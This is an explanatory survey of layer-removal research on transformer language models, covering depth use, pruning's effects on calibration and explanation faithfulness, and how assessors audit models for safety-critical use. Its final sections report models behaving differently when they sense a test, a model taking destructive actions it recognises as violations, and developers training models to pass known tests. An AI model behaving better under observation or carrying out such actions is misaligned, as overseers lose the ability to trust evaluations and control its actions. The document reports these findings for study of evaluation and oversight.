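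A layer that barely responds to changes in its input may still be unsafe to remove. For example, a layer that added the same large vector to every input would pass on each change exactly, but later layers might rely on that vector and fail without it. Exponential growth in variance also requires the updates to grow with the stream, so they would not become relatively smaller as they do in the 1/√n calculation. A weak response to the input and a small relative update are different properties, and bypassing a layer does not test either one on its own.

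Sun, Song and colleagues propose slowing the growth with LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input in layer l by 1/√l. The input to a sublayer is then half its usual size in layer 4 and an eighth of it in layer 64. They report that this gives better pretraining results than ordinary pre-norm in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, and that the improvement carries over to finetuning. They attribute the gains to deeper layers contributing more.

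Under the simple model of equal updates, the fix could make deep layers' updates smaller relative to the stream, rather than larger. If each update shrinks in proportion to its input, the squared length of the stream after 64 layers is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64, or about 4.7. The next update then has a relative size of 0.06, compared with 0.125 without the fix. Training could enlarge the weights to compensate, so only an experiment can show whether the fix makes a trained model depend more on its deep layers.

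*LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested LayerNorm Scaling in networks of up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate separately for each method and depth. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers but were worse at 512. These results concern the final loss and do not show which layers the models used, but they are evidence against LayerNorm Scaling as a general fix.

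### Growing a model layer by layer

The most direct evidence that training matters comes from models that share a design but reach their full depth in different ways. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) tests MIDAS, which starts training with only a few layers. It periodically copies four layers from the middle, inserts the copies beside the originals and continues training, so the copies can gradually diverge. The paper also introduces a variant, LIDAS, that copies the layers at the exact centre of the stack. It compares both methods with ordinary training and with LayerNorm Scaling in models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

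The table gives results for the larger size, in which every model has 24 layers. The reasoning exercises are short artificial tasks, such as tracking the values assigned to variables.

| Training | Loss on new text | Mathematical word problems | Reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
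| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

To find out how much the late layers contributed, Kapl and colleagues used the tuned lens to read an answer after every layer. On one of the reasoning exercises, the ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer, so stopping early reduced their accuracy more. The grown models also had higher depth scores, the measure Csordás and colleagues used to test whether harder problems use deeper layers.

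LayerNorm Scaling did not increase the use of depth on any of these measures. The model with the fix had a lower depth score than the ordinary model and reached its best accuracy earlier. The smaller models gave the same result. Kapl and colleagues call the fix's benefits minor, although the table shows a gain of almost ten points on the reasoning exercises. A model can thus improve on a test without relying more on its last layers, so the better pretraining results of Sun, Song and colleagues do not prove their explanation.

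The ordinary and grown models are all pre-norm and have nearly the same loss, but they depend on their late layers to different degrees, so pre-norm cannot be the whole reason that late layers are dispensable. The grown models relied more on their full depth, even though they contain layers that began as exact copies.

Training also affected how much damage swapping layers caused. Swapping single layers did little harm to either kind of model, except near the input. With longer blocks, the ordinary model soon deteriorated, while the grown models lost relatively little with blocks of up to four layers and stayed above chance after some swaps of eight-layer blocks in the middle. But reversing four consecutive layers harmed the grown models more than swapping blocks did, especially when the reversal crossed a boundary between two of the inserted blocks.

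The order of layers within each group of four therefore mattered more than the order of the groups. The attention updates also followed a repeating pattern, growing from the first layer to the last within each middle block. Researchers who bypass one layer at a time in such a model could miss that four layers work together as a unit. This supports Sharkey and colleagues' warning that the borders between layers may be the wrong places to divide a network.

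### How sparsity and training settings affect depth

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, examined other choices that might make deep layers more useful. They use "sparsity" broadly for anything that reduces how many connections or weights take part in a computation. They hypothesize that fewer interactions slow the growth of the residual stream's variance, letting deep layers contribute more.

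The researchers first trained pre-norm models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers of the same width. To judge a layer, they replaced it with the linear map that best imitated it and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. This is a stricter test of usefulness than deletion, because a layer fails if a linear map can reproduce its work, even if deleting it would harm the model.

According to the paper's text, the share of useful layers fell from 75% in the 12-layer model to 53% in the 32-layer model, but a table in the same paper gives 100% and 56%. Either way, the deeper model had more useful layers, and its perplexity was slightly better, at 13.47 compared with 13.72. The extra layers helped, but with diminishing returns.

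Muhtar and colleagues then varied one setting at a time in 16-layer models. Changing weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, was the clearest test of their hypothesis because it leaves the architecture unchanged.

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Useful layers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 11 |
| 3.0 | 773.42 | 10 |

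Variance fell as weight decay increased, but the number of useful layers rose at first and then fell, so low variance alone is not enough to make layers useful. Longer training texts had a similar effect. The number of useful layers rose from 11 to 13 as text length increased from 256 to 2,048 tokens, then fell to 12 at 8,192 tokens, although variance kept falling.

Changes to the architecture also had small effects. Making all the attention heads in a layer share some of their calculations halved the variance and raised the number of useful layers from 13 to 14. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, had 15 useful layers, compared with 13 in an ordinary model. Both used about a billion parameters for each token, but the mixture model had seven billion in total, so the two differed in size as well as sparsity. In all these comparisons,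 only one or two layers crossed the 10% threshold.

Combining several of these choices had a larger effect, raising the share of useful layers in a 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters from 53% to 75% and average accuracy on two benchmarks by 4.6 points. Muhtar and colleagues present their mathematical argument as a simplified guide, not a full account of a trained transformer. But their results show that the number of dispensable layers can change with the training settings even when the architecture stays the same, so finding many such layers in one model is weak evidence that another model with the same architecture has many too.

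### When removing deeper layers does more harm

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, report that deeper layers were generally harder to remove from two large models, contrary to the assumption behind much of the argument so far. They removed single layers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which have 80 layers each, and measured perplexity on web text. Removing one of the first few layers could raise perplexity above 10,000. After those layers, the damage increased with depth. They conclude that the shallower layers are more redundant than the deeper ones.

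The results conflict with earlier ones partly because the studies measured damage differently. Gromov and colleagues relied mainly on exam scores, often after healing, whereas Chen and Wei measured perplexity without healing. Perplexity can reveal damage that exam scores miss, including the loss of the late layers' effect on the output. Csordás and colleagues found that this effect is about as large as that of the early layers.

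Later layers can partly make up for a removed layer, and the number available depends on its depth. In an 80-layer model, 70 layers come after layer 10 but only five come after layer 75. If two layers contribute equally, removing the lower one could therefore do less harm, making it look more redundant. But damage from removing a lower layer also spreads more widely, which has the opposite effect. The observed curve combines both effects, so it does not measure each layer's contribution separately.

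Even if removing a deeper layer does more damage than removing its shallower neighbours, the damage can still be small for most layers, so a deeper layer may be removable for many purposes.

Chen and Wei also tested whether the place of normalisation affects this pattern. They trained a pre-norm model and a post-norm design of their own, called KEEL, on the same 250 billion tokens. KEEL updates the stream as follows:

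new h = Norm(L × h + f(Norm(h)))

Here f is an attention or feed-forward sublayer and L is the number of sublayers. In ordinary post-norm, the part of the gradient that follows the skip connection shrinks by a factor of about √2 at each sublayer. After 64 sublayers it would be about four billion times smaller, so the lowest layers would hardly learn. Multiplying the old stream by L preserves more than 99% of this part of the gradient over the same 64 sublayers.

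KEEL returns its stream to a standard size after every sublayer, so the square-root calculation does not apply, and an update of a given size turns the stream by the same angle at every depth. Yet after the critical first layers, removing deeper layers did more damage in both KEEL and the pre-norm model. The growth of the pre-norm stream is therefore unlikely to be the cause of this increase.

The design made some difference. Removing shallow layers raised perplexity more in KEEL than in the pre-norm model, which Chen and Wei interpret as less redundancy in that part of the stack. KEEL also scored higher on GSM8K, 43.8% against 38.1%, when both models had 512 sublayers and the same peak learning rate. Better use of the shallow layers could explain the higher score, but the result does not establish this, because the new design also changes how well the whole model trains.

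## What layer removal can tell an assessor before safety-critical use

The damage from removing a layer depends on a model's training as well as its design, so nobody can use results from one model to vouch for another. An assessor deciding whether a hospital, railway or power company may rely on a language model must test that particular model. Besides its average score on known questions, the assessor needs to know how the model will fail on untried inputs, and whether its good answers come from sound computation or from a shortcut that happens to work on the test cases.

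Suppose a model reads a nurse's notes and marks each patient as urgent or not urgent. In the test records, most urgent patients came by ambulance, and the model relies on the word "ambulance". It scores well on those records but would miss a patient with a heart attack who came by taxi. Layer removal would not reveal this fault, though it can give the assessor other useful information about the model.

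### What removal can and cannot supply

An assessor can bypass layers one at a time on triage prompts to find which ones the model's decisions depend on. The assessor can then examine those layers with other tools, or repeat the test for another task, such as calculating doses. If both tasks depend on layer 15, any later change to that layer is a reason to retest both. The results hold only for the prompts and replacement value used, and they can miss a layer if other layers compensate when it is bypassed.

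Removal can also test an explanation from another tool. Suppose a probe can read the severity of a patient's symptoms from the stream after layer 12 but not before it, and the assessor concludes that layer 12 computes severity for later layers to use. If that is right, removing layer 12 should change decisions on prompts where severity matters and make severity harder to read from later layers with a newly trained probe. If neither happens, the explanation is wrong or another layer can supply the same information. If both happen, the explanation is more credible, though layer 12 may also do other things.

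The drop in accuracy after removing a layer doesn't show what the layer computes. In a model that triages patients from written notes, removing a layer that detects the word "ambulance" could lower accuracy as much as removing one that weighs symptoms. The assessor would learn more by deleting the word from the notes and running the intact model again, which requires no access to its layers.

Removal experiments are most relevant to safety when a company wants to use a pruned model, because the altered model is then the product. An assessor can detect changes by running the pruned and original models on the same prompts, but the comparison has to go beyond exam scores. Pruned models can fail at simple arithmetic, for example, while still doing well on multiple-choice tests.

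### Confidence and explanations after pruning

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a pruned model's confidence matches how often it is right, and whether explanations of its answers reflect what it relied on. Accuracy measures neither property. The researchers removed up to 16 attention sublayers one at a time, starting with those that had the lowest Block Influence scores, and kept all the feed-forward sublayers. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. These models have 32 or 36 layers, so the largest cuts removed about half of the attention sublayers.

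The study used eight tests. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice exams, and BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions. TweetEval, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 ask whether a short text, such as a film review, is positive or negative. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another.

Accuracy usually fell by less than six percentage points after eight layer removals, but the decline was not always steady. On Rotten Tomatoes, Qwen3-4B was 12.8 points below its original score after eight removals, only 3.3 points below after twelve, and 34.1 points below after sixteen.

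A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Tropeano and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 51 right, or 85%. It answers the other 40 with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 26 right, or 65%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, compared with zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

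To explain the models' answers, the researchers used LIME and Kernel SHAP, two tools that vary the words of an input and estimate from the changes in output how much each word matters. An explanation is faithful if the words it picks out are the ones the model relied on. Two measures test this:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the important words

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the important words alone

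Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive, and the explanation picks out the word "superb". If confidence falls to 40% without that word, comprehensiveness is 0.5. If the model is 85% confident when given only that word, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Tropeano and colleagues repeated the test with the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the text and averaged the results.

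The table gives some of their results, with LIME as the explanation tool.

| Model and test | Attention sublayers removed | Accuracy | Calibration error | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, BoolQ | 8 | 77.7% → 76.5% | 0.029 → 0.071 | 0.282 → 0.112 |
| Llama 3 8B, BoolQ | 1 | 82.1% → 82.0% | 0.060 → 0.059 | 0.384 → 0.088 |
| Llama 3 8B, BoolQ | 16 | 82.1% → 80.7% | 0.060 → 0.121 | 0.384 → 0.373 |
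| Mistral 7B, ARC-Easy | 8 | 80.9% → 79.8% | 0.077 → 0.089 | 0.266 → 0.280 |
| Qwen3-8B, SST-2 | 8 | 91.9% → 91.3% | 0.058 → 0.041 | 0.354 → 0.359 |

For Llama-2-7B, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant, but the calibration error more than doubled and comprehensiveness fell by more than half. In Llama 3 8B, a single removal cut comprehensiveness from 0.384 to 0.088, and three more brought it back to 0.342, while accuracy hardly changed. After 16 removals, comprehensiveness was close to its original value, but the calibration error had doubled. An assessor who measured only one of these properties could not infer the others.

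Tropeano and colleagues report that pruning worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and test. It also made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 cases, counting the two explanation tools separately. The main exception was the Qwen models, which became better calibrated on the three tests of positive and negative texts. They suggest that confidence and accuracy may have fallen together on those tests, which would narrow the gap between them.

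The results on faithfulness are harder to interpret than those on calibration. Both faithfulness measures subtract one confidence from another, so they tend to shrink when a model becomes less confident. Suppose confidence on a yes/no question falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after pruning, and deleting the important words lowers it to 0.5 in both the original and pruned models. Comprehensiveness then falls from 0.4 to 0.1, even though the pruned model may rely on the same words as before. The results also depend on the explanation tool. For Llama-2-7B on BoolQ, Kernel SHAP showed only a drop from 0.118 to 0.096, which was not statistically significant. Each faithfulness figure also comes from only 200 examples and one wording of the prompt.

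A less faithful explanation can look as sensible as a faithful one. Four annotators marked the words they thought relevant in a small sample of texts, and the explanations matched their choices only slightly less as more layers were removed. A doctor who checks whether the highlighted words make sense might therefore not notice that the model no longer depends on them. But the annotators often disagreed with one another, so this part of the evidence is weak.

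A change in calibration can cause harm even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a hospital lets its model decide alone whenever its confidence is at least 0.9 and sends all other cases to a doctor. The original model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, ten of them in cases it decides alone. The pruned model also makes 100 mistakes, but 40 of them are in cases it decides alone. The hospital would have to use fresh test results to choose a new threshold for the pruned model. Tropeano and colleagues recommend measuring calibration and faithfulness throughout pruning and stopping when they deteriorate.

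### Five hundred triage prompts without a changed decision

Suppose a tester bypasses one layer of the invented triage model on 500 prompts, and every decision stays the same. This shows that the model can make the same decisions on those prompts without that layer, but it doesn't show that the layer doesn't matter for triage in general.

If bypassing the layer changes a fraction p of all decisions, the chance of seeing no change in 500 independent prompts is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.006, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of changed decisions is about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer. At that rate, a group of hospitals that sees 100,000 patients a year would have 600 changed decisions. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 prompts without a change.

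Even this bound assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the cases the model will handle. If all 500 prompts describe adults, the bound does not apply to children. A random sample can also miss rare conditions. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, about 61% of random samples of 500 would include no one who has it. The altered model could decide differently for every patient with that condition, and the tester would usually miss it.

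The tester also has to choose the layer before seeing the results. Suppose the tester instead bypasses each of 32 layers in turn and reports the one that changed nothing. If bypassing any one layer really changed 0.6% of decisions, and the results for different layers were independent, there would still be an 81% chance that at least one layer showed no change. Testing the chosen layer again on new prompts would solve this.

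Counting decisions also misses changes in confidence, which could move cases across the hospital's threshold. A low average KL divergence would not rule out large changes, because a few prompts can have much higher values. If the intact model overlooks patients who came by taxi, the altered model may overlook the same patients, and the test would record perfect agreement.

### Whether an assessor has to look inside

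Ordinary tests also use a finite number of prompts. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite this as one reason to give assessors access to a model's internals. With black-box access, an assessor can only enter inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and internal vectors and finetune it.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. The results depend on which inputs the assessor thinks to try. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers. With internal access, an assessor can use gradients to search for inputs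 that make the model fail, including nonsensical-looking strings that a person would be very unlikely to try.

They also describe a test for whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. A black-box assessor could only compare answers to example questions, while a white-box assessor could train a probe to detect whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the probe failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not treat the two groups differently, though one failed probe would not prove it.

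Casper and colleagues hope that understanding a model's computations will let assessors predict its behaviour for whole classes of inputs, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this thoroughly for large models. Layer removal requires the internal access they ask for but does little to help assessors make such predictions, because the experimenter still runs a limited set of prompts and sees only how the outputs change.

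*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box tests. Assessors can repeat these tests easily, and the results come from the system as people will use it. Layer removal produces results from an altered model, so they cannot replace tests of the intact system unless the company is going to deploy the pruned model. The paper leaves open when an assessor needs more than black-box access.

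Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that companies keep AI out of many safety-critical and financial settings because they can't see inside it well enough to limit its mistakes. In some cases, such as mortgage assessments, the law requires an explanation that companies can't give. Amodei wants a kind of brain scan that would find most of a model's faults. In an exercise he considers an early step towards this, one team deliberately put a fault into a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he thinks it is too early for governments to require such scans, because nobody could yet say what the law should demand. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic hopes better explanations will give it an advantage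 in industries that value them.

Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that either black-box testing or interpretability will become highly reliable without a breakthrough. Black-box tests can fail because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Interpretability faces difficulties such as errors in the tools and the tendency of models to pack many concepts into the same neurons. Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability, so that one may catch what another misses.

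His main concern is deception by future systems far more capable than people, which is a harder problem than checking a triage model. But one of his reasons also applies to triage models, because hospitals are full of unpredictable situations. He thinks it is generally implausible to be very confident about any complex property of a complex system across a range of such situations. He and Amodei both want assessors to use interpretability, and they disagree mainly about how reliable it can become.

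In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) writes that his team at Google DeepMind has since given up trying to understand models completely and now favours methods that researchers can check on measurable tasks with today's models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he praises probes as simple and boring but effective. Layer removal is also simple, and under this approach it should be judged by whether it helps an assessor predict failures that ordinary tests miss. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in a model, as in Amodei's example, and comparing assessors who may remove layers with those who may not.

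### Closed models, system cards and the law

Outsiders without the weights cannot run these removal tests and have to rely on what the developer reports, often in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 names three methods for examining the model's internals that the company tried while assessing its alignment, none of which removes a whole layer. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's internal vectors. Attribution graphs trace how internal features contribute to an output. Sparse autoencoder features are combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts.

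The card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also reports an experiment that resembles an ablation. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to the model's awareness of being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse, became modestly more common. The model may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it might also suspect a test when it encounters misuse in real use. In its later card for Mythos 5, Anthropic cites internal analyses as evidence that the model recognises some of its destructive actions as violations while it carries them out.

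Casper and colleagues point out that calls for audits often don't specify how much access the assessor should have. They cite New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools and the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which set quality standards for several high-risk uses and provided for outside oversight. They also cite the US standards agency NIST, which has emphasised that an explanation should correctly reflect why a system produced its output. This is close to what Tropeano and colleagues mean by faithfulness. Casper and colleagues don't describe any of these as specifically requiring or recommending layer removal.

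Developers object that internal access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Google told the EU in 2021, while lobbying on the Act, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and propose ways to give access while keeping the weights on the developer's servers. An assessor could send instructions to the developer's computers, which would run the test and return the results. The assessor could also develop tests on a mock model before submitting them to run on the real one.

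Layer removal would suit a service that lets assessors test a model without giving them its weights. An assessor could request the model's triage decisions with layer 15 bypassed and receive only those, which would reveal far less about the weights than the model's internal vectors could. Casper and colleagues warn that designing a service flexible enough for thorough audits but still secure remains an open problem. Assessors could instead work at the developer's premises under confidentiality rules. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear safeguards, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine facilities on site.
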